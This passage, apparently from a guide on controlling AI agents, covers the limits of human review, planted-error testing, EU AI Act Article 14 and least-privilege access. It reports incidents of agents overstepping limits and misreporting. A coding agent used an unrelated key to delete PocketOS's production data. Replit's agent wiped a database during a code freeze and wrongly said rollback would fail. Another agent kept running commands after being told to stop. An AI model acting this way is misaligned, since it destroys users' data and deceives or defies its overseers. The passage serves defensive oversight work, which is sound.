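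The Financial Times obtained a briefing for an internal Amazon meeting on 10 March. The newspaper reported that an early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites this alongside CNBC's report of a note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible. Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site.

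Reporters described two new review rules at Amazon. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the Financial Times's claim that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change. Business Insider reported a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 critical systems. Engineers working on those systems had to document each change and get two reviews of it before release, according to NDTV's account of the Business Insider report.

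Amazon said in a published correction that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval requirement for engineers who use AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon outright denies the reported rule on senior sign-off and says that the Financial Times has corrected parts of its report, so citing the rule as fact would be unwise. The 90-day reset is easier to believe, because it reportedly applied to particular systems, while Amazon's denial concerns a rule for people who use AI. The dispute over causes is partly about wording, since an engineer who follows an AI tool's bad advice can cause an outage without using any code that the tool wrote.

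Amazon apparently already required two-person approval before the reset, so the reset partly enforced an old rule. *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that before the outages, the requirement was missing in some cases and people bypassed it in others. An operator can avoid this problem by having its release software reject any change without two recorded approvals.

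A second reviewer also might not have caught the wiki error, unless they knew the system well or checked the page's date. Amazon says its systems let one engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, a problem that more reviewers would not fix. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about the company's cloud business, complains that Amazon puts more energy into defending the reputation of AI than that of its engineers.

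The 90 days would have ended in June 2026. Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether outages became rarer or whether it kept the two-person rule. In October, its senior engineers told colleagues in a memo to start using AI in their daily work as soon as possible. The memo, which appears in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), also calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed as measures of performance. This criticism applies to human review in general, because the number of completed reviews does not show how many errors they caught.

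### How many cases people can review

Two of the retailer's six candidate remedies are forms of approval. If each review takes three minutes, the two remedies need very different amounts of staff time.

| | Refunds a day | Review time a day | Value covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every refund | 2,000 | 100 hours | $160,000 |
| Approve refunds over $200 | 160 (8%) | 8 hours | $56,000 (35%) |

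If one person can review carefully for six hours a day, the retailer needs 17 reviewers to approve every refund, or two to approve only the larger ones. The larger refunds average $350 and the rest about $57, so an hour spent reviewing the larger ones covers about six times as much money as an hour spent on the rest.

The $200 rule is meant to catch failures such as the agent adding a zero to a refund, not the small wrong refunds that followed the prompt edit. It should apply to the total refunded on an order, or the agent could pay $300 as two $150 refunds without anyone's approval.

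The average workload understates the staffing a firm needs, because requests arrive unevenly. Suppose one reviewer is on duty at any time over a ten-hour day. The 160 refunds arrive at an average of 16 an hour, and the reviewer can handle 20. A standard formula for queues, which assumes that both arrivals and review times vary at random, gives the average wait before a review begins:

wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

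Here s is the average review time and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the work fills. With s at three minutes and ρ at 0.8, the wait is 12 minutes. If requests rise by a fifth after Christmas, ρ reaches 0.96 and the wait grows to 72 minutes. The reviewer would then be under pressure to spend one minute on each case instead of three. The retailer needs a plan for this, such as calling in a second reviewer when the queue passes 20 cases. Otherwise, refunds may stay prompt only because the reviewer has stopped checking them.

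### Why reviewers miss errors

People are worse at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. At the retailer's normal error rate, a reviewer handling 160 refunds a day would see only one or two wrong ones.

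Coding agents provide a large, recent test of human review because many ask the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic named the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Resilient Cyber reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests at that time. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

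A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers have stopped paying attention. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. At the retailer, where 1% of refunds are normally wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. To measure reviewers' attention, someone has to know which cases were bad.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

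Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

These numbers come from a company explaining why it was replacing permission requests with its own classifier. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers working on real projects might catch more. The decline over a session may also be partly misleading, because people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Even if the true catch rate were three times as high, people would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

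The results also show that the testers would have added little to the classifier. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. If their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The classifier and the testers tended to catch the same obvious cases, so putting a tired person behind an automatic check may add less than their separate catch rates suggest.

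Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work.

Even attentive reviewers can accept a machine's wrong recommendation, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced classified only 45% correctly when the suggestion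 was wrong.

Training people about AI does not seem to remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including practice in judging AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 85% on average, compared with 73% for those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped somewhat, but the result does weaken the case for the retailer's retraining remedy.

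In June 2026, news sites reported that Amazon considered human review of AI a failure. The reports come from one interview that Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, gave to The Register (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*; Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Brandwine said that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones.

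The interview, as these sites report it, contains no measurements, though Brandwine's description fits Anthropic's. Hembree notes that Amazon also has a commercial interest in fewer human checkpoints, because it sells the services customers use to run agents. The interview doesn't contradict the reported reset in March, because two engineers who review an occasional change to a checkout system have a different task from someone who approves commands all day.

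Brandwine instead suggests making a named person responsible for whatever their agent does, even if they did not approve each step. That gives people a reason to set up their agents carefully, but it does not catch errors by itself.

A more fundamental objection is that weak review can make a bad system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He argues that the policies therefore give agencies a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. IBM has similarly warned that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", as quoted by The Next Web.

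Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. This seems a reasonable standard for a private operator too. If the retailer hired 17 reviewers who caught one wrong refund in seven, its managers could tell the board that a person approves every payment, and would feel less urgency about fixing the prompt. But Green's argument is weaker where records can settle whether a decision was right. A refund reviewer can look up the delivery date, while an official reviewing a prediction that someone will commit a crime has no such record.

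### When reviewers do catch errors

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a computed risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a software fault that made the system show wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

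This evidence comes from real work that affected families, though not from a randomised experiment. Unlike Anthropic's testers, the staff had heard the details of each report and could consult the county's records, so they could form their own view of a family and notice when the score did not fit.

The value of human review also depends on whether people are better than the AI at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help where people alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt where the AI outperformed people.

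For the retailer, this suggests dividing the work. Software can compare an order date with a deadline 2,000 times a day without becoming less accurate. A person is more useful for judging whether a photograph shows damage from the post or from a month of wear, as long as people are better at this than the model.

People may also pay more attention to larger and less frequent decisions. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before starting work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than caught errors, but they show that people read the plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

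The refund agent has few plans to approve, but the retailer can group its decisions in a similar way. If 40 refunds for a faulty kettle need approval, an employee could decide once whether the fault justifies a refund, and software could apply the decision to every customer who bought that model. The employee would then have time to investigate the fault properly, and grouping only makes sense if they do, because a wrong decision would affect all 40 customers.

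### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can check little more than whether it sounds plausible. After the bad edit, the reviewer might have read in the summary that a return met the policy and had no reason to disagree. The table lists records that would let a reviewer check whether the summary is correct.

| In the agent's account | What the reviewer also needs | Error it could reveal |
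|---|---|---|
| The customer returned the item in time | The delivery date, the warehouse's scan of the parcel and the deadline | A late return |
| The policy allows an exception | The policy's text, with its date | An outdated or invented rule |
| The refund equals the price paid | The request to the refund tool, the original payment and any earlier refunds | A wrong or repeated amount |
| The item arrived damaged | The customer's message and photograph | A claim that the agent accepted without evidence |

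These records should come directly from the retailer's systems. If the agent retrieves and copies them into its summary, the same mistake can affect both the decision and the evidence for it. In the Amazon incident, the date of the wiki page alone might have made the engineer hesitate.

The order in which reviewers see information may also matter. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide before seeing it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with explanations alone, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A firm that chooses the review screen its staff prefer could therefore choose a less effective one.

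The retailer could show its reviewers the records first and reveal the agent's decision only after they have made their own. If this raised the average review from three minutes to four, reviewing the 160 larger refunds each day would take nearly 11 hours instead of eight.

Refusing should also take about as much effort as approving. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a form and a conversation with a manager, a reviewer with a long queue will be tempted to approve doubtful cases. The hotline staff overrode wrong scores despite a similar obstacle, but relying on that would be unwise.

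### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An operator can measure its own catch rate much as Anthropic did, by putting cases with known errors into the queue. Airports use a similar method called threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags to check whether screeners notice them.

The retailer could add three invented refunds a day to the 160 real ones, which would take about nine minutes of review time. A few precautions make the results more reliable:

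- The software must never pay a planted refund, whatever the reviewer decides.
- The errors should resemble real ones, so the retailer can copy them from refunds that its audits found to be wrong.
- They should appear at random times, including the end of a shift.
- Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted cases but not which ones they are.
- Managers should use the results to improve the review process, because staff who fear punishment may look for signs of a planted case instead of checking the refunds.

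After 20 days, the retailer has planted 60 errors. If reviewers caught 42, the catch rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from just under 60% to about 80%.

The retailer can also use this number to estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose the reviewers correctly stopped 21 real refunds in the same 20 days. If they catch 70% of errors, the queue probably contained about 30 wrong refunds (21 / 0.7), so about nine went out. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the catch rate will look too high and the estimate of missed errors will be too low.

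Checking for fatigue takes longer. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors in the first half of a shift and 60% in the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the retailer would need about 80 planted errors in each half, according to the formula for comparing two pass rates. At three a day, planting all 160 would take nearly eight weeks. If reviewers do catch fewer errors in the second half, the retailer can shorten review sessions or alternate them with other work.

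Planted cases also raise the share of wrong refunds in the queue from 1% to nearly 3%, which may help reviewers stay alert. But the measured catch rate may then apply only while the planting continues.

The catch rate is incomplete without the number of valid refunds that reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted error. If reviewers refused 2% of valid refunds, about three customers a day would not get money they were owed, so someone should recheck a sample of refusals.

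The same test works for the daily audit, whose alert becomes less reliable when auditors overlook errors. The retailer could plant errors to measure how many the auditors overlook.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. INNOQ's *Article 14*, a plain-language guide, adds that they must be able to intervene and override the system.

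These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so *Article 14* does not generally require a person to approve each decision. But when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, nobody may act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

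The 2026 amendments postponed some of the Act's rules, including Article 14, but not the monitoring duty in Article 72. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, including those on machinery and medical devices.

The requirement that people oversee a system "effectively" will be difficult to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address such a requirement. An inspector can confirm that a system has an override button and that staff attended a course on automation bias, but the doctors in Pakistan had also been trained and still made more mistakes when the advice was wrong. A bank preparing its credit-scoring system for December 2027 could offer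 planted-error results as more direct evidence, although Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate for reviewers.

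## Limiting what AI agents and staff can reach

Software enforces access limits by blocking forbidden actions, whoever requests them, so the limits, unlike human review, don't depend on someone noticing an error. They follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or agent only the access its task needs. This reduces the blast radius, or how much damage one wrong action can do.

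Most access limits would not have stopped the wrong refunds, because paying refunds is the agent's job. They protect against rarer and larger failures, such as an agent deleting every order record. The table lists nine steps in a workable order and roughly how long each would take a firm of the retailer's size.

| Step | For the refund agent | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke exposed credentials | Cancel every password or access key found in files, logs or messages | Hours |
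| Give the agent its own identity | Stop using the login of the engineer who installed it | A day |
| Narrow and time-limit its permissions | Let it read orders and request refunds, but not delete orders | Days |
| Separate test from production | Test with a payment service that pays nobody | Weeks |
| Block or delay irreversible commands | Hold every deletion for several days | Days |
| Protect the backups | Keep copies in an account the agent cannot log in to | Days |
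| Restrict outgoing traffic | Allow connections only to the services the agent needs | Days to weeks |
| Log every action | Record each command, who sent it and the result | Days |
| Name who can switch the agent off | The on-call engineer, with a deputy | An hour |

The last step is so quick that the retailer could take it on the first day.

### An access key in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

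The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. To do so, it used an access key, which works like a password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but Railway accepted it for other commands, including deletion. In nine seconds, one command removed the volume and the backups stored in it.

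A firm that finds a stray key should cancel it with the service that issued it, because copies may survive in backups and in the code's history even after the file containing it is deleted. Cancelling a key stops every program that uses it, so if nobody is misusing the key, the firm can create a replacement first. It should then search employees' computers and shared code for other stray keys.

Stray keys are a particular problem with agents, which may look for a way around an obstacle. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that in security tests, agents often try other routes when they cannot complete a task. If the retailer narrows the refund agent's permissions but leaves old keys within reach, the agent may find and use them. The retailer could also have its software end the task and call an employee when a service repeatedly refuses the agent's requests.

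### The agent's own identity and permissions

Many agents work under an employee's login and can do everything that employee can. This was reportedly the case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, caused a 13-hour outage. According to the report, Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody had to review their changes.

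Amazon disputes much of this and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), in a statement that TechTarget dates to 20 February 2026. It says the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. The statement doesn't include a duration. Employees told the Financial Times that this was at least the second disruption involving the company's AI tools, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

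Both accounts point to excessive permissions. Engadget quotes Amazon as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and Amazon's safeguards now include mandatory peer review for production access. A second person's approval has the same weaknesses as any human review, so it works best when the role's permissions are also narrowed.

Amazon also argues that the same fault could occur with any developer tool or with a manual change. O'Reilly similarly says of PocketOS that AI amplifies existing problems. This is fair, but agents can use broad permissions in ways that people rarely do. An engineer who ran into mismatched credentials probably wouldn't search unrelated files for a key and use it to delete a disk. Permissions that staff have held for years without trouble may therefore be too broad for an agent.

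theCUBE's *Amanda Grady & Marcelle Howard, ServiceNow* (2026) reports Grady's view that agents are a category of identity, neither machine nor human, and need access controls of their own. ServiceNow sells AI platform products, so it has an interest in the idea, but there are practical reasons to agree. If the refund agent has its own login, the order system's log shows which actions were the agent's, and the on-call engineer can cut it off without locking out a colleague.

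Firms also have to decide what that login should allow. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway offers keys for a whole account, one workspace or one project. PocketOS's key covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that the steps for creating a key did not make the choice obvious, while Crane says that Railway's keys could not be restricted at all. Even as Abdelwahab describes them, the three kinds of key differ in where they work, not in which commands they allow. A firm that wants a key only for managing domains therefore needs a limit on commands as well.

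The retailer could go further and issue a new key for each conversation. The website already knows which customer has logged in, so its software can create a key that opens only that customer's orders and expires when the conversation ends. If the retailer has 400,000 customers and someone tricks the agent into revealing order details, the agent can reveal only one customer's orders instead of all 400,000 customers'.

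Time limits on keys help most when keys are forgotten. If an engineer leaves one new key a week in a file and each key lasts 90 days, about 13 of them work at any moment. If each key lasts an hour, the chance that any work at a random moment is 1 in 168. A time limit does little against an agent that is misusing its own key, because the software around the agent normally keeps renewing the key.

### Why a rule in the prompt is weaker than a permission

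One of the written rules for PocketOS's agent was never to run destructive or irreversible commands in Git, a program that stores the history of code, unless the user explicitly asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted this rule and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model writes such explanations afterwards. But Crane says the rule matches the instructions that Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent.

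A rule in the system prompt makes a forbidden action less likely, but it is only part of the text the model works from. An error message, a retrieved document or a persistent customer can make the action more likely again. The model also has to recognise that the rule applies. A rule about Git does not cover commands sent to a hosting company, and "never touch production" does not help if the agent mistakes a production disk for a test disk.

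The system enforces a permission outside the model, so no wording in the conversation can override it. When the agent's software sends a command with its key, the server checks whether that key allows the command and rejects it if not.

The difference grows with use. Suppose the refund agent has the technical ability to delete orders, and a rule against doing so fails in one conversation in 100,000. At 10,000 conversations a day, the chance of at least one failure in 30 days is

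1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 95%

If the agent's login cannot delete orders, the chance that the agent will delete one is close to zero, unless somebody has set the permission wrongly or left another credential where the agent can use it.

Some rules still have to go in the prompt, such as how to judge a customer's photograph of a damaged item. The retailer should use permissions to enforce every limit that software can check, including the return deadline.

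### Keeping test and production apart

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, NDTV reported. Lemkin was no more than 12 days into an experiment with the agent from Replit, whose tools let people build apps by describing them. He had declared a code freeze, a period without changes, and had told the agent to show him every proposed change first, according to SFist (2025).

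After Replit's AI agent deleted a company's live database, chief executive Amjad Masad wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* quotes his post, which said that Replit had started rolling out "automatic DB dev/prod separation to prevent this categorically". The agent would work on a development database, while the published app kept its data in another. Fortune (2025) reported two further remedies: a better rollback system and a planning-only mode in which users can work with the agent without risking live code.

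In Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and a published app gets a separate address for the production database. The documentation says that development changes therefore don't "directly" modify live data. But an agent can still write faulty code that deletes customers' records after someone publishes it, so firms need to test code before release as well as separate the databases.

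Environments are separate only if neither can reach the other, whatever they are called. PocketOS had a staging environment, but its agent found a key that worked on production. A developer had a similar problem in September 2026, when Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, *'I broke something'*, 2026). The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, but the test copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the working files (InternetUA, *«Я щось зламав»*, 2026). While clearing out the copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted the originals, even though it had completed ten earlier tasks in the same project without trouble.

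In that case, read-only access to the working files would have prevented the deletion. To check that its own test environment is separate from production, the retailer can have an engineer use the agent's test login there to try to change one production order and pay a one-cent refund. Both attempts should fail. Software can repeat the check before every test session, since a later change may reopen the connection.

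### Delaying deletions and protecting backups

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover PocketOS's data, and PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Once Railway's chief executive stepped in, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Railway had separate disaster backups at another site.

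Railway then added a 48-hour delay to volume deletions requested through its API, the interface for other programs (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). These had taken effect at once, although deletions made on its website already waited 48 hours. Abdelwahab says the company also delays the deletion of backups and plans to make each key's level of access clearer. In May 2026, Railway released point-in-time recovery, which restores a database to its state at a chosen moment.

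Less is public about what PocketOS itself changed. Crane's post, written before the recovery, mostly lists what suppliers should do. Crane later went through the agent's rules, the session log and PocketOS's current infrastructure in an interview for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*.

Crane demands that destructive commands require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One option Crane suggests is typing the volume's name, but an agent can do that too. A code sent to an employee's phone is safer, provided the agent cannot read the phone's messages, but it would also stop every automatic clean-up job until someone responded. A delay before commands take effect lets those jobs continue and leaves time to reverse a mistake.

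The delay before a deletion becomes permanent has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a little-used database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, 15 hours before the retailer's engineers return. The retailer could set a four-day delay, or alert whoever is on call to every deletion. *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, from Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, describes a 30-day delay, but users can also empty the trash immediately. An agent with permission to delete should not have permission to empty the trash.

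A delay also protects data only from the commands it covers. An agent that cannot delete a volume may still be able to delete every record inside it. In summer 2026 a Railway customer, denseflux, complained in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* that an agent had wiped a production database. Railway's automated account replied that the company could not restore data after user-initiated actions, including those its agent took for the user.

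The retailer therefore needs backups that the agent can't reach. They should be in a separate account, and the software that writes them should be able to add copies but not change or delete old ones. In the September case, the developer kept everything in one place, and the agent also destroyed the file contents and history stored in the Git repository. Git could still list thousands of files but could not restore them.

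More frequent backups reduce how much the retailer can lose. With nightly copies it could lose the records of up to 2,000 refunds, and with hourly copies about 83. How long it keeps the copies also matters, because if an agent corrupted order records for nine days before anyone noticed, a retailer that kept seven days of backups would have only corrupted copies. The retailer should also restore a backup every few months to check that it works.

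### Restricting outgoing traffic

An agent with internet access can send data to strangers or act on someone else's systems. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems during security tests. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests. By September, Anthropic had counted four incidents with this cause.

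In these cases, the weakness was in the setting that was supposed to enforce the limit, and nobody had checked it. Anthropic says it had relied largely on that one layer of defence. It has since made several changes to isolation and monitoring, and has asked partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow similar practices:

- Tests run by default in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model itself.
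- Access keys stay outside the sandbox.
- Someone verifies the isolation before every evaluation.
- An automatic monitor watches the model's actions and can end the run and alert a person.
- The prompt says which systems are off limits.

Anthropic also moved its own high-risk security tests to stronger isolation. It recommends telling models "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second sentence becomes false if someone leaves a connection open, and the model may then mistake real systems for part of the exercise. The instruction is a useful extra layer, though weaker than a working block on access.

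Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April, which included blocking all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. An agent that can reach the internet from a test system can harm other people even if the system holds no customer data. Other firms could easily overlook such systems too, because they look harmless.

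The retailer can block all of the refund agent's outgoing connections except those to the model supplier, the order system and the payment service. This would not stop the agent from misusing an allowed connection. If it could email customers, for example, it could still send one customer's address to another.

### Logs and the off switch

Logs may be the only way to discover what an agent did. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but the company found the incidents in July, by reviewing records of 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

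Each log entry should record the agent's identity and any approval, along with the tool calls and replies that investigators need. The agent's login should be able to add entries but not edit them. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, asks whether logs contain enough information for a person to undo the damage by hand. An entry such as "updated address" does not, because it leaves out the old address.

Staff should also trust these records over what the agent tells them. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. He might have given up if he had believed the agent.

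To switch off the refund agent, the engineer should disable its login at the order system and the payment service, because telling it to stop is unreliable. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. The engineer should also cancel any queued refunds, which would otherwise go out after the agent had stopped.

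The retailer already lets the on-call engineer disable the refund tool without approval, and it should name a deputy in writing with the same authority. Nobody should be criticised for a reasonable false alarm, because an unnecessary hour offline costs about $200 in staff time, while an agent paying refunds at three times the normal rate would send out about $3,300 every ten minutes. The retailer can practise disabling the tool once a quarter and time how long it takes. It also needs an emergency contact at each supplier, because a public post is a poor way to reach a supplier when customers are waiting.

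PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too fast for a person with an off switch to save it. An off switch can reduce harm that continues for minutes or days, but faster failures need limits that are already in place.

### What employees can reach

People's access also needs to be limited, especially where it lets them change the agent or its controls. The retailer might divide the main rights as follows.

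| Right | Who holds it | Safeguard | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the live prompt | Three employees can propose edits, but none can publish alone | Software publishes an edit only after tests and a second person's approval | Monthly |
| Change an alert threshold | The support manager proposes, and the finance team approves | The log keeps the old value and the reason | Quarterly |
| Read customers' conversations | Auditors, with names hidden; an investigator can see the full text for one day | Every viewing creates a record with a case number | Quarterly |
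| Give the agent new permissions | Two engineers, who cannot approve their own requests | Each permission has an expiry date | Monthly |

An employee who can edit the live prompt directly can bypass every test, as someone at xAI did with Grok's prompt. Access to alert thresholds is a less obvious risk. The support manager has to deal with every alert, so after a busy week they might be tempted to raise the audit threshold from 7 wrong refunds to 10. That would cut the daily chance of catching the bad prompt edit from 87% to 54%.

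Some jobs involve releasing software but don't require access to everything in it. Railway, for example, lets administrators mark an environment as restricted, so that other members can release code to it but cannot view its settings or logs.

How often to review these rights depends on how quickly they go out of date. Suppose 40 employees hold at least one of them, and two of the 40 leave or change jobs each month. If the retailer removes old rights only at reviews, an average of three people will have access they no longer need with quarterly reviews, and an average of 12 with yearly reviews. It is better to remove rights on the day someone leaves or changes jobs and use reviews to find any that were missed.

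A manager who receives a list of 40 names to confirm will probably approve them all. The list is more useful if it shows when each person last used each access right, and if rights unused for 90 days lapse unless the manager asks to keep them. Temporary access avoids part of the problem because it expires on its own. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing (always-on) access to systems containing model weights or customer data.

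### What tighter access costs

This work can take many engineers away from other projects. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It also stopped some of its security tests while it added protections. A retailer with one agent has far less to do, but it also has to divert staff and delay other work.

Narrow permissions can block legitimate tasks that nobody thought of when setting them. If the refund agent can open only the logged-in customer's orders, it cannot help someone returning a gift that another person bought. If a tenth of refunds are for gifts, staff would have to handle 200 a day, at a cost of about $500. The retailer could fix this by letting the agent open that one order when the customer enters a code from the gift receipt.

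A firm can find many such problems in advance by recording which permissions the agent uses before removing the rest. Two weeks of records is not enough. If the agent needs a permission once every 30 days on average, at random times, there is about a 63% chance (e^(−14/30)) that 14 days of records won't include it. After 90 days the chance falls to 5%. Yearly tasks would still be missing, so the firm should ask staff about them.

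Delaying deletions would also add to the retailer's storage costs, because a nightly job that deletes and rebuilds a test database would leave several old copies on disk. The retailer could exempt test databases, as long as the exemption depends on the account that holds the database and not on the database's name.

Staff need a way around the limits in an emergency. If the payment service fails at night and the on-call engineer lacks the access to repair it, customers wait until morning. After one such night, engineers may start keeping a powerful key in a private file, which recreates the problem that PocketOS had. A safer option is an official emergency account that gives broad access for two hours, alerts two managers when someone opens it, and leaves a log for a colleague to read the next day. The AI agent should not be able to use this account.

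Permissions also tend to build up again, because people complain when they have too little access but seldom when they have too much. Suppose the retailer grants two temporary exceptions a month and forgets to remove one in four. After a year, it has six permissions that nobody decided to keep. If every exception instead expires after a week, the forgotten ones end automatically, and an employee who still needs the access has to ask again.

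## Ranking remedies by risk and feasibility

The retailer's investigators proposed six remedies, ranging in cost from about $1,500 to $1.1 million a year. The retailer cannot introduce them all at once, and some would stop the same errors, so it needs to rank them by how much harm each one prevents and what it takes to put in place.

### A method in five steps

1. Set apart the harms that are too grave or too permanent to trade against cost.
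2. Estimate the yearly loss from every other failure.
3. Estimate how much of that loss each remedy would prevent.
4. Estimate what each remedy needs: money, staff time, delay, and any other work that has to come first.
5. Rank the remedies by net saving, then change the doubtful figures and rank them again.

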